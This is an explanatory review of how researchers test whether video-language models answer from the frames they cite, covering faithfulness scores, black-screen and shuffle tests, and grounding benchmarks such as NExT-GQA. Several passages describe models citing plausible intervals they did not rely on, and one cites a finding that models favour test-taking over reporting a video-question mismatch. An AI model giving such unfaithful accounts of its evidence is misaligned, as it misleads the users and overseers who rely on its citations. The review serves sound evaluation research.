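# Do video-language models answer from the frames they cite? Attribution and localisation tests

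## How a video-language model answers, and what it means to use a frame

A video-language model is an AI system that takes frames sampled from a video, along with text, and produces text. It usually joins a vision encoder, which turns images into lists of numbers, to a large language model. People use these models to ask questions about recordings, and many of the models can also cite a timestamp or interval to support an answer. Attribution research tries to establish which frames an answer depended on. Temporal localisation research tests whether a model can give the start and end of the moment a question refers to.

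Suppose a 40-second home video shows a girl and a dog in a garden. Between seconds 18 and 26, the dog knocks over a bucket and the girl refills it with a hose. A model is asked, "What does the girl do after the dog knocks over the bucket?" The options are that she refills it with the hose, puts on her coat, feeds the dog, climbs the tree or waves at the camera. The model picks the hose and cites seconds 18 to 26. These lengths are typical of NExT-GQA, a benchmark in which human annotators marked the moment that supports each answer. Its videos average 40 seconds, as *DiffGround* (2026) reports, and the marked moment takes up roughly a fifth of that.

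The frames from those eight seconds may well have produced the answer. But a frame at second 35 might show the bucket upright and full with the hose next to it, which would reveal the answer without showing the event. The wording alone also makes refilling a fair guess, and the model could rule out the other four options because they have nothing to do with a bucket.

Published benchmarks contain many questions that a model may be able to answer without the video. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar, 2026) gives one that asks about the techniques a person uses with "the clay and clay mould", where only one option mentions a clay mould. Another asks for two materials, and only one of the five options names two. A third asks which floor Shibuya Sky is on, which a model may know from its training text. Other questions need the frames, such as "what is the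 dog doing", because the wording gives no hint about which of five ordinary dog activities is right. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a proprietary Google model, scored 86.7% on the five-option benchmark NExT-QA with the video and 40.3% without it, against 20% for chance. When it had the video, the model may still have used the frames on questions it could have guessed, so 40.3% is not the share of questions on which it ignored the video. In one case the video led the model to answer wrongly that a girl picked up cooked food with her hands, while the runs without video gave the correct answer, tongs.

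### From frames to an answer

Software samples frames from a video and gives the model only those frames. It often samples at a fixed rate, such as one frame per second, or takes a fixed number spread evenly over the whole video. *Map the Flow* (Kim, Kim and Han, 2025) used eight frames per video. For the garden video, that would be one frame every five seconds, so only one or two would fall within the bucket episode.

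A frame that the software never sampled cannot contribute to the answer. How much this matters depends on how long the event lasts. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) describes a test set with 24 frames per video. On real-world videos of up to 40 seconds, this leaves gaps of at most 1.67 seconds, and all 10,023 queries kept at least one frame of the relevant evidence. Sampling misses brief events much more often. *Moment-Video* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of events that mostly last a second or less, and people inspected the sampled frames for 300 of its questions. At one frame per second, the frames showed 41.7–44.3% of the necessary events, depending on the model's input settings, compared with 90.0–97.4% at eight frames per second.

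That inspection also found correct answers that cannot have come from the event. At one frame per second, the frames given to GPT-5.4, a proprietary OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced, contained none of the necessary evidence for 125 questions, yet it answered 23.2% of those correctly. At eight frames per second, four open-weight models of 27 to 31 billion parameters had sufficient evidence for at least 278 of the 300 questions, but answered only 21.2–31.6% of those correctly. Having the right frame in the input is therefore necessary for using it, but not sufficient.

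The system cuts each sampled frame into small square patches. With T frames of height H and width W, and patches p pixels wide, there are T × (H/p) × (W/p) patches. The vision encoder turns the patches into vectors, and a projection layer maps these vectors into the space in which the language model represents words. The language model handles the resulting visual tokens much as it handles pieces of text. Kim and colleagues' setup has 144 tokens per frame, so eight frames make 1,152.

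The system then puts everything in one sequence, with the frame tokens in order of time and the text of the question after them. Gou, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on How Video-LLMs Answer Video Questions*, describe the same order for the four open 7-billion-parameter models that they mainly studied. In each layer of the language model, tokens exchange information through causal attention:

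Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M) V

Here Q, K and V are matrices that the layer computes from the tokens, and d is a scaling constant. The softmax turns the scores into weights, and each token takes in a weighted mixture of the others. The mask M makes this causal by giving later tokens zero weight. Its entries are 0 where a token draws on itself or an earlier token, and −∞ where it would draw on a later one.

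Because the frame tokens come before the question, the model processes them without any information about what the user wants to know. Tokens for later frames can also draw on earlier ones, so when the model reaches the question, the tokens for second 35 may already carry information about the spill at second 20. Tracing an answer to one frame's tokens inside the model is therefore not the same as tracing it to that frame of the video.

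The model computes a probability for every possible next token, including the option letters, from the final layer's vector at the last token in the sequence. It generates longer answers one token at a time. If it also cites "18 to 26 seconds", it generates those numbers in the same way, and nothing in this design requires them to match the frames that made the hose option likely.

Actual models differ from this outline in ways that matter for attribution. Qwen3-VL, an open model family that appears in several of the audits, puts a text timestamp before each group of frames, so text and video alternate. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the model also merges each 2 × 2 block of visual features into one token and adds features from three levels of the vision encoder directly to the first three layers of the language model. Its predecessor, Qwen2.5-VL, merges each pair of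 consecutive frames inside the encoder, as *TimeLens* (2025) notes. Blacking out one frame therefore changes tokens that also represent its neighbour.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

When the model cites seconds 18 to 26, it offers a kind of explanation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect the reasoning process behind the model's output. The cited interval is plausible if it matches the moment a person would point to, and faithful if the answer depended on it.

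A citation can be plausible or faithful without being both. If the model based its answer on second 35 but cited seconds 18 to 26, the citation would be plausible but unfaithful. If a frame at second 31, in which the girl holds out her hand, led the model to answer wrongly that she feeds the dog, citing second 31 would be faithful but implausible, because no annotator would have marked that frame.

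Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgements of the explanation or human-provided correct labels, because both push the result towards plausibility. This rule is hard to follow in video research, where the most common check compares the model's interval with an annotated one. They also argue against treating faithfulness as all-or-nothing. Every explanation simplifies, so it is always possible to find a counterexample, and it is more useful to ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which models and inputs.

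### Sufficient and necessary frames

To measure faithfulness, researchers usually change the input and record what happens to the output. The standard scores come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. Let x be the full input, r the part offered as evidence, and m the probability that the model gives to the answer it originally chose. Then:

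comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's confidence in its answer when the evidence is removed. A high value means that the evidence was necessary, at least in part. A negative value means that the model became more confident without the evidence, which would be odd if the evidence were the reason for its answer. Sufficiency is the drop when only the evidence is kept so, confusingly, a *low* score means that the evidence is sufficient.

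The table shows both scores for the garden video, calculated from invented probabilities. In every row the model gives the hose option a probability of 0.90 and cites seconds 18 to 26.

| What the answer rests on | Without the cited frames | Cited frames alone | No frames | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cited frames | 0.35 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| Either the cited frames or second 35 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
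| The wording and the options | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| The cited frames together with earlier ones | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The model that answers from the wording gets the best sufficiency score because it needs no frames to reach its answer. Its sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores are also almost the same as those of the model that can use either the spill or the full bucket at second 35, and only the run with no frames distinguishes the two models. So a sufficiency score means little without that baseline. A low comprehensiveness score is also ambiguous, because it can mean that the model did not use the cited frames or that other frames could replace them.

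Both scores also have the problem that deleting part of an input can produce something unlike anything in the training data, as *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) points out for text. Eight black seconds in the middle of a video are unusual, and the fall from 0.90 to 0.35 might be partly caused by the black frames themselves. One remedy is a matched control, in which researchers black out the same number of frames elsewhere and compare the two drops. DeYoung and colleagues themselves call the measurement of faithfulness an open question.

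### Three questions about dependence

Much confusion in this field comes from treating three questions as one: whether an answer depends on the video at all, whether it depends on the annotated moment, and whether it depends on the frames the model cites.

Removing the whole video shows whether a model's answers depend on it. In *The Cost of Conversation*, greying out all 24 frames cut accuracy to between 0.0% and 7.9% on the Charades videos, so those answers clearly needed visual input. This result does not show which frames they needed or whether the order of the frames mattered. Order is hard to isolate because it reaches a model through more than the images. In Qwen3-VL, the position codes attached to the tokens also carry it, and *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) found that correcting these codes after a shuffle recovered part of the lost performance.

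Testing whether a model depends on the annotated moment requires a narrower edit. When Liu and colleagues removed only the frames showing the critical events, the accuracy of the open model Qwen3.6-27B fell from 30.7% to 15.7% on 300 questions. With no video, it scored 8.0% on the full set of 1,000. The 15.7% and 8.0% scores come from different question sets and frame settings, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that frames outside the annotated moment help the model answer some questions correctly.

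To test whether a model uses the frames it cites, researchers have to start from the model's own citations. Agreement with the annotation is a poor substitute. On NExT-GQA, the main score counts an answer if it is correct and at least half of the cited interval lies inside the annotated one, as *What You Ask is What You Ground* (2026) explains. A model that answered correctly from second 35 but cited seconds 18 to 26 would get full credit if the annotation covered the cited seconds. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Evidence*, note that a model can produce a correct interval by finding the event, by answering without looking at the video, or by learning where annotators tend to place intervals and how long they make them. Even a model that finds the event may not need its frames, meaning that its confidence in the answer barely falls when they are removed.

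It also matters which model's answer a test measures. *Recalling the Past to Answer the Present* (2026) describes a check in which an independent model has to recover the correct answer from the cited clips alone. This is a sensible way to verify a benchmark's evidence, but it shows only that the clips are enough for the checking model. Another model, given the whole video, may have based its answer on other parts of it.

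The table matches the main kinds of test to the three questions. The last row covers agents, which are systems that search a video over several steps and use software tools to fetch frames.

| Kind of test | What researchers do | Which dependence it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-video edits | Blank, freeze or shuffle all the frames | On the video at all; shuffling addresses only the order |
| Asking for the moment | Compare the model's interval with the annotated one | None directly; it measures whether the citation is plausible |
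| Attention maps | Read the weights on each frame's tokens | None securely |
| Attention blocking | Cut chosen links between tokens and run the model again | On the video, or on the annotated moment, according to the links cut |
| Single-frame scores | Mask frames one at a time or in combinations | On the annotated moment, and on the cited frames if researchers compare the scores with the citation |
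| Masking with a matched control | Mask the evidence, then equally many other frames | On the annotated moment, or on the cited frames if those are the ones masked |
| Agent replay | Restart a saved run with one thing changed | On the cited frames, if the change is to what the agent fetched; Piercy and colleagues change when the options appear, which tests the use of options instead |

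## Tests that blank out, freeze or shuffle the whole video

The simplest way to check whether an answer depends on the video is to alter the video and ask the same question again with the same options. Researchers black out every frame, repeat one frame for the whole duration or shuffle the frames. These tests require only the model's answers, so they also work on proprietary models whose internals outsiders cannot inspect.

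### Questions that one frame can answer

The tests originated in work on older, smaller models. In *Revisiting the "Video" in Video-Language Understanding* (2022), Buch and colleagues used CLIP, a model that matches images to text, to pick a single representative frame from each video. According to *Not Another Text Benchmark* (Chakraborty, Wang and colleagues, 2026), that frame was enough for question answering and retrieval. Lei, Berg and Bansal described the same tendency in *Revealing Single Frame Bias for Video-and-Language Learning* (2022). A model could therefore do well on such benchmarks without following any event from start to finish.

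### The Visual Dependency Gap

In *Accuracy Without Grounding*, Lee (2026) ran black-screen tests on twenty models. Sixteen are open-weight models with 2 to 78 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen and InternVL families. Lee used the other four through online interfaces, and only two of them, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, are proprietary. Both are small models that newer ones have since replaced.

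For each question q, Lee defines the Visual Dependency Gap (VDG) as:

VDG(q) = 1[correct with the original video] − 1[correct with a black screen]

Each bracketed term is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. If a model picks the hose when given the garden video and the tree when given a black screen, the gap is +1. If it picks the hose both times, the gap is 0. If it picks the hose only when given the black screen, the gap is −1. The average gap over many questions is the accuracy with the video minus the accuracy with the black screen.

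A gap of 0 can mean that the model did not need the video or that it failed either way. Lee separates these cases for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 600 four-option questions from the benchmark Video-MME. The models were right only with the video on 31% of questions, right both times on 30%, right only with the black screen on 6% and wrong both times on 32%. Lee concludes that 70% of the questions are answerable regardless of visual input, but that figure includes the 32% that the models got wrong both times. With a black screen, they got only about 37% right, and guessing alone would give 25%.

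The gap is also unreliable for single questions. Lee re-encoded the videos with heavy compression, which made the pictures somewhat worse but left the content in place. Qwen2-VL-7B then lost 32 of its correct answers and gained 27 new ones, so about one answer in ten switched between right and wrong. Some of the switches between a video and a black screen are therefore presumably not caused by the missing content. The three models also differed in which questions they needed the video for, and only 10.3% of questions had a gap of +1 for all three.

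Averages for each type of question are more informative. For questions about visible attributes, such as colour, the gap was 38 to 46 points. On MVBench, another benchmark, questions about what a person will do next were also hard to guess, with 20–38% correct on black screens and 64–68% with the video. Questions about scene transitions were much easier to guess. LLaVA-Video-7B got 86% of them right with a black screen and 94% with the video, and Lee attributes this to question wording that reveals the transition. On questions about unexpected actions, Qwen2-VL-7B scored higher with a black screen (76%) than with the video (70%).

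Temporal reasoning had the smallest gap on Video-MME, at −2 to 9 points for the three models. (A text version of the paper's main table gives 16 to 25 points, but those figures nearly duplicate the action reasoning row and contradict both the prose and the detailed breakdown, so they look like a copying or conversion error.) Lee infers from the small gap that the questions cannot separate temporal understanding from guessing. But the breakdown suggests that the three models mostly failed to get the answers from the video, since they scored only 40–46% on these questions with it. The newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a gap of 22.5 points on the same type of question, so the videos do contain usable evidence.

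### From a black screen to the original video

Lee also divided the gap into steps by adding two conditions between the black screen and the original video. One repeats a single randomly chosen frame for the length of the video, and the other shows all the sampled frames in random order. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| What the model sees | Accuracy | Gain over the previous row |
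|---|---|---|
| Black screen | 33.3% | |
| One frame, repeated | 42.5% | 9.2 points |
| All sampled frames, shuffled | 57.2% | 14.7 points |
| Original video | 63.0% | 5.8 points |

The three gains add up to the full gap of 29.7 points. The largest comes from seeing more than one frame, as it does for most of the sixteen open models. Restoring the frame order changed accuracy by between −0.8 and +7.8 points, depending on the model. Lee concludes that no current architecture uses temporal order at this sampling rate, but that is too strong for the Qwen2.5-VL family. Restoring the order raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 5.8 points, which is about 35 of the 600 questions and a fifth of its gap. It raised the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 7.8 points, out of a gap of 32.6.

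Even those gains may not be due to order alone. Qwen2.5-VL merges each pair of consecutive frames, so shuffling makes it merge frames from unrelated moments. Some of the lost accuracy could come from that merging.

The gain from seeing more frames is ambiguous too, because a single random frame will often miss the moment that matters. Only one or two of the eight frames from the garden video show the bucket episode, so a random frame would miss it at least three times in four, while a test with all eight shuffled frames always includes it. The model may therefore do better because it has found one good frame, without combining information from several. Buch and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing their frame instead of drawing it at random.

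There is some evidence that models are bad at combining frames. Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026), in *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, cut still images into quarters and asked questions that no single quarter could answer. The proprietary model Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40% when the quarters appeared one after another as four frames, and 76% when they appeared together in one picture. Qwen2.5-VL-7B went from 4% to 48%, and people from 84% to 96%. It therefore seems likely that much of what Lee calls frame diversity is the benefit of more chances to see the right frame.

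Lee's sampling rate limits what the shuffling can show. The models received one frame every four seconds and at most 32 frames per video, so for a ten-minute video the frames were about 19 seconds apart. Shuffling them changes the order of scenes, but even before shuffling, the frames mostly didn't capture the direction of a movement or the order of two quick actions.

To rule out sparse sampling as the cause of the small gap on temporal questions, Lee repeated the black-screen test at rates from 0.5 to 24 frames per second. Lee did not shuffle the frames in these runs, so they cannot show whether order matters at higher rates. The runs used about 100 questions, and the results varied more with frame rate than Lee's description suggests. Qwen2-VL-7B's gap was −1 point at rates up to 2 frames per second and 10 to 13 points at rates of 4 or more. Lee does not say whether the 32-frame limit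 still applied. If it did, the higher rates would have made no difference for any video longer than about a minute.

### Does accuracy come apart from visual dependence?

Lee's main claim is that a more accurate model does not necessarily rely more on the video. Lee supports this with McNemar's test, which compares two models on the questions that only one of them answers correctly. On 462 questions from MVBench, InternVL2-8B did better than Qwen2-VL-7B with the original video (p = 0.0003), but their results did not differ significantly with black screens (p = 0.53).

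This result suggests the opposite. InternVL2-8B led the other model by 7.2 points with the video (74.2% against 67.0%) but by only 1.6 points without it (47.6% against 46.0%), so most of its lead came from using the video. The more accurate model also had the larger gap between its scores with and without the video. Of the three models Lee compared this way, LLaVA-Video-7B was the least accurate and had the smallest gap.

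To support the claim, Lee would need models that are about equally accurate but have clearly different gaps. A comparison on Video-MME comes closer. Qwen2-VL-7B did not score significantly higher than InternVL2-8B with the video (64.4% against 60.3%, p = 0.09), but it did on black screens (p = 0.0008). However, the lack of a significant difference does not show that the models are equally accurate, and this pattern appeared in only half of Lee's resamples of the data. The published counts also imply accuracies of about 69% and 72%, which do not match the percentages in the text. Lee does not report a direct test of the difference between the two gaps, which would have been more convincing.

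Across the twenty models, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.90 between accuracy and the gap, or 0.85 without two models that appear to have malfunctioned, although Lee describes the correlation as weak. It is partly arithmetic, because the gap is accuracy minus black-screen accuracy, and accuracy varies more between models than black-screen accuracy does. The gap adds information mainly when two models differ on black screens. The best example is Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL2-2B, which scored 51.4% and 51.3% with the video but 40.7% and 29.5% without it.

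Lee's scores for Qwen3-VL are doubtful. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 11.6 points below its predecessor, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and Lee presents this as a regression in how the newer family uses video. Yang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *INFACT*, found the opposite order on a benchmark that takes some of its questions from Video-MME and MVBench. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 55.7% on questions answerable from the video, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 53.1%. On questions that also need outside knowledge, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 54.1% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 50.3%. Qwen3-VL's low scores may therefore come from Lee's setup.

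Two of the six large models that Lee ran in 4-bit form, which saves memory by storing each weight less precisely, appear to have malfunctioned. InternVL2-76B scored 30.8% with the video and 35.7% without it, while the 2-billion-parameter version scored 51.3% with the video. InternVL2.5-78B scored 45.2% with black, shuffled and original videos. Lee attributes the first result to the loss of precision and bases no claims about model size on the 4-bit runs. A score that barely changes with the input could also mean that the frames never reached the model properly.

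### When the model should refuse or change its answer

Multiple-choice tests that use a black screen usually have no option for saying that the video is blank, so the model has to pick another answer and researchers count how often it is right. Sethuraman and colleagues included a correct answer for each altered video. They asked which step in a cooking video came first, which came last or what order the steps came in. The wording suggested the usual order, such as cutting before cooking and cooking before serving. The models saw the same steps in a different order, a black video or an unrelated video. For the reordered video, the correct answer followed the order on screen. For the other two, it was that the video was blank or did not show the action.

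| | Black video | Reordered steps | Unrelated video |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100.0% | 94.9% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.3% | 69.1% | 72.4% |
| GPT-5-nano | 56.8% | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 14.9% | 16.0% | 19.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 14.2% | 13.6% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 15.6% | 20.4% | 23.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 18.1% | 17.2% | 20.5% |

Reordering is a stronger test than random shuffling because the wording suggests a specific wrong answer. Across the three conditions, between 56% and 70% of the models' errors were the answer that the usual order would suggest, compared with 2.6% of people's errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 69.1% on reordered steps, which is good evidence that it can read order from a video, at least when each step is a separate, visible segment. The open models mostly did not show this ability.

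Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores also show why a black video is a poor substitute for a missing one. The model nearly always answered as though a black video showed a recipe, but it usually recognised when an unrelated video did not show the action. Its accuracy on black videos fell from 9.3% to 1.0% as their length increased from 10 to 45 seconds, although the longer videos contained no more information. GPT-5-nano recognised black videos much more often but did badly on reordered ones. Recognising a blank screen and identifying events in a real video seem to be separate abilities.

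How much the video matters also depends on the prompt. Sethuraman and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B's next-token probabilities when it saw a real video and when it saw a blank one. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The divergence was 4.27 with a neutral prompt and 0.48 with a prompt that pushed an answer. When they used random noise instead of a blank video, it was 1.98 with the neutral prompt and 0.10 with the other. They ran this measurement only on this model.

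Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *V2P-Bench*, found that the answer format affects how often models refuse to answer questions that don't match the video. They paired videos with questions about other videos and tested two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and MiMo-VL-7B. With multiple-choice questions, where the prompt told the models to give only an option letter, they refused only 6.4% and 3.9% of the time. When the team removed the options and let the models answer freely, the refusal rates rose to 96.7% and 93.6%. The models could apparently detect the mismatch, but the multiple-choice format kept them from reporting it. Zhao and colleagues instead took the low multiple-choice rates as a sign that models learn to be good test-takers and neglect the facts.

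Blind scores are hard to compare between papers because some prompts let models decline to answer. Zhao and colleagues report that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 1.4%, 9.6% and 3.0% on their four-option questions without the video, far below the 25% expected from guessing. The scores are so low because the prompt allowed the models to answer "Z" if a question needed the video. Zhao and colleagues had also filtered out questions that models could answer from the text, but filtering cannot push a guesser's expected score below 25%. In Lee's test, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the lowest black-screen accuracy of the twenty models, at 23.7%, and the second-largest gap. If it sometimes declined to choose an option for a black screen, part of that gap would come from declining and not from better use of the video.

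### Changing the order of frames

Yang and colleagues built a separate score for sensitivity to order. They selected questions whose answers depend on the sequence of events, gave each model 16 frames per video, and then shuffled or reversed the frames. Their Temporal Sensitivity Score counts only questions that the model got right at first:

TSS = (number right at first and wrong after the edit) / (number right at first)

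The reported score is the mean of the shuffling and reversal results. A higher score is better, because the original answer should no longer hold once the order has changed. The team tested twelve open models of 7 to 34 billion parameters and two proprietary ones, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. The table gives the scores for seven of them.

| Model | Questions that the video can settle | Questions that also need outside knowledge |
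|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.537 | 0.719 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.318 | 0.402 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.207 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.269 | 0.243 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.244 | 0.237 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.201 | 0.103 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.206 | 0.000 |

Gemini 3 Flash changed its answer on 72% of the order-dependent knowledge questions, and Qwen3-VL-8B did so on 34%. These results and Gemini 2.5 Pro's result on the cooking videos make it hard to argue that current models ignore order altogether. Lee's shuffling test included no proprietary models.

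Eight of the open models scored exactly 0.000 on the knowledge questions, which may reflect the design of the questions more than the models' abilities. The order-dependent questions ask whether the steps of a procedure are in a correct sequence, so there are only two possible answers. A model that always answers "correct" will be right about every video in the proper order and will never change its answer, which gives a score of exactly 0. InternVL3.5-8B did respond to order on the other group of questions, so it is not insensitive to order in general. The score can also be misleading when the original procedure is incorrect. Yang and colleagues made the incorrect procedures by shuffling the steps, and shuffling them again will usually leave them out of order. A model that keeps answering "incorrect" would then be right but would be scored as insensitive.

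A changed answer does not prove that the model was following the order either, because shuffled frames are also an unusual input. The team checked this by applying the same edits to questions that do not depend on order. Across seven open models, 4.5–9.0% of those answers changed, compared with 14.0–28.0% of answers to order-dependent questions, so most of the effect comes from order. The team did not publish this comparison for the two proprietary models, so it is unclear how much to subtract from Gemini 3 Flash's score.

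Using frame order to answer a question is also a different ability from noticing that the order is wrong. When Sethuraman and colleagues asked models to spot manipulated videos, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 91.3% of the spatial changes, such as inserted objects, but only 30.6% of the temporal ones, such as shuffled frames and cuts. People found 97.0% of the temporal changes. Qwen2.5-VL-72B found 2.8% of them, no more than the version with a tenth of its parameters.

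### Answer options made of frames

Chakraborty and colleagues left the video intact and replaced the usual written answer options with short series of frames from the video. They used 1,108 questions about what happens just before or after a certain action in home videos from the Charades dataset. One option is correct, one shows the same frames in reverse, one mixes frames from across the video, and one shows what happened after the action when the question is about what came before, or vice versa.

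Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 73.87% with text options and 30.00% with visual ones, where guessing gives 25%. Kimi-K2.6, a more recent open model, had the highest score of the ten models with visual options, at 33.45%. Rewording the prompt made little difference to Gemini's scores.

The text and visual versions of the questions offer different wrong answers, so the results don't by themselves show that models pick the right sentence without knowing which frames support it. The visual version uses reversed and mixed-up frames, while the text version uses descriptions of actions from other videos, which a model can reject because those actions never happen in the video shown. Harder text options lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score only to 71.48%, but they did not require it to tell a sequence of frames from the same sequence reversed. People found that difficult too, and ten volunteers scored only 44% on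 a subset of the visual questions.

Another task showed the opposite effect. Models were given the beginning of a simulated video of stacked blocks and had to choose how it would continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 69.62% when the options were frames and 45.12% when they were captions that GPT-5.4 had written from those frames. So visual options are not harder in general, and captions can omit details that the model needs.

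The most relevant result for citations comes from a smaller test with 20 videos. Chakraborty and colleagues removed the moment of contact, such as the instant a shoe leaves a foot, from some versions. They then showed the model that frame and asked whether it had been in the video. The ten models scored between 50% and 60%, where guessing gives 50%, and people scored 80%. The figures are rough because there were so few videos, but a model that cannot recognise whether a frame was in the video is unlikely to reliably identify which frames it used.

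### Why these tests cannot identify a frame

Suppose a model answers the garden question from second 35, where the full bucket stands next to the hose. A black screen removes that frame along with all the others, so the model can no longer answer correctly and gets a gap of +1. Shuffling moves the frame but keeps it in the input, so the answer stays the same. Another model might recognise the refilling from a single frame at second 24, inside the annotated moment, and it would get the same results on both tests.

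Tests of order have the same limitation. If shuffling changes an answer, the model was using the order of some frames, but the test doesn't show which ones. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their score does not locate the cues behind a model's decisions. To tell whether a model used second 24 or second 35, researchers have to alter one and leave the other alone.

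## Benchmarks that ask the model to mark the moment

Another approach is to have the model mark the moment that supports its answer, then compare that interval with the one annotators marked.

### Scoring an interval

Researchers mostly use two measures of agreement. If A is the annotated interval and P is the predicted one, then:

IoU = |P ∩ A| / |P ∪ A|

IoP = |P ∩ A| / |P|

Intersection over union (IoU) is the time the predicted and annotated intervals share, divided by the total time they cover together. Intersection over prediction (IoP) is the share of the predicted interval that lies inside the annotated one. The table shows both for a 40-second video in which annotators marked seconds 12 to 19.

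| Predicted interval | Shared time | Time covered by either | IoU | IoP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 to 16 s | 2 s | 7 s | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| 5 to 25 s | 7 s | 20 s | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0 to 40 s | 7 s | 40 s | 0.18 | 0.18 |

IoU counts the two-second prediction as a partial miss and scores it below the 20-second one. IoP penalises only predicted time outside the annotation, so a model can get a perfect score by citing a single frame inside it. IoP therefore suits questions that one frame can answer, while IoU suits tasks in which the model has to find where an event starts and ends. The two measures are equal whenever the prediction contains the whole annotated interval.

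NExT-GQA's main score, grounded accuracy, counts a question if the answer is correct and the IoP is at least 0.5. If the model answers correctly in all three rows, only the first row counts.

### NExT-GQA

Some earlier benchmarks paired answers with times, but the best known used television shows and tended to test whether a model could find the right subtitles. In *Can I Trust Your Answer?*, Xiao, Yao and colleagues (2023) built NExT-GQA by adding times to questions from NExT-QA. They kept questions about causes and the order of events, and dropped descriptive ones, such as where a scene takes place, because the whole video often shows the answer.

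Over two months, 30 undergraduates marked 10,531 moments for 8,911 questions. At least two people annotated each question, and the final interval was set after a further check. When the question and its answer referred to different times, the annotators marked the time of the answer. When the evidence appeared more than once, they marked every occurrence, but nearly 90% of the questions have only one marked moment.

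The models were all open and are small and old by today's standards. FrozenBiLM, the most accurate in the main comparison, has 1.2 billion parameters. The models chose among five options and did not give timestamps, so Xiao and colleagues inferred an interval from each model's attention weights. They took the frame with the highest weight and extended the interval to nearby frames whose weights were above a cut-off. They chose the cut-off that maximised grounded accuracy.

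FrozenBiLM answered 69.1% of the questions correctly, and its grounded accuracy, which is a share of all questions, was 15.8%. About 23% of its correct answers (15.8/69.1) were therefore grounded, not 16% as the paper's introduction states. On a tenth of the test questions, people answered 93.3% correctly and had a grounded accuracy of 82.1%, so about 88% of their correct answers were grounded.

If answering and localising were independent, grounded accuracy would be the product of the two success rates. The table compares that product with the published figure.

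| | Correct answers | IoP of at least 0.5 | Product of the two | Grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenBiLM | 69.1% | 22.1% | 15.3% | 15.8% |
| SeViLA | 68.1% | 22.9% | 15.6% | 16.6% |
| Temp[CLIP] | 59.4% | 25.5% | 15.1% | 15.2% |
| VGT | 55.7% | 25.3% | 14.1% | 14.4% |

FrozenBiLM's interval was good on 23% of the questions it got right and 20% of those it got wrong, so the quality of the interval was almost unrelated to whether the answer was correct. For people, the figures were 88% and 61%.

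The intervals the models cited were hardly better than chance, so they don't show that the models answered without using the relevant moment. The published random baseline has a mean IoU and a mean IoP of 21.1% each. It seems to cite the whole video every time, which would make the two equal. Only 8.7% of its intervals reach an IoP of 0.5, so FrozenBiLM's 22.1% looks respectable by comparison.

However, FrozenBiLM's mean IoU of 7.1% suggests that its intervals were short, so a fairer comparison is a short interval placed at random. The annotated moment takes up about 21% of the video, so a single frame picked at random would fall inside it about 21% of the time, and its IoP would then be 1. Intervals this close to random would look independent of the answers whatever the answers depended on. They may reflect the method used to extract them more than the model, since attention weights can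 be a poor guide to what a model uses.

### Frames from inside and outside the moment

Xiao and colleagues also ran two tests that do not rely on attention. In one, they trained versions of the models on the text alone. The text-only version of FrozenBiLM scored 56.7%, compared with 69.1% for the version with video. This comparison is stricter than showing the model a black screen, because they trained the text-only version to answer without video.

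In the other test, they drew frames only from inside the annotated moment or only from outside it.

| | Text only | Frames from the whole video | Only from inside the moment | Only from outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenBiLM | 56.7% | 69.1% | 68.5% | 68.2% |
| Temp[CLIP] | 50.3% | 59.4% | 59.8% | 59.1% |

The video raised FrozenBiLM's accuracy by 12.4 points, but leaving out the annotated moment lowered it by only 0.9 points. Temp[CLIP]'s accuracy fell by 0.3 points. These small drops are much better evidence that the models did not need the annotated frames than the attention intervals are. Xiao and colleagues conclude that many answers came from language shortcuts or from irrelevant parts of the video.

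Frames outside the moment may also show the answer, as with the full bucket in the garden video, so the rest of the video shouldn't be called irrelevant. This is more likely in NExT-GQA because its videos have fairly uniform backgrounds and few scene changes.

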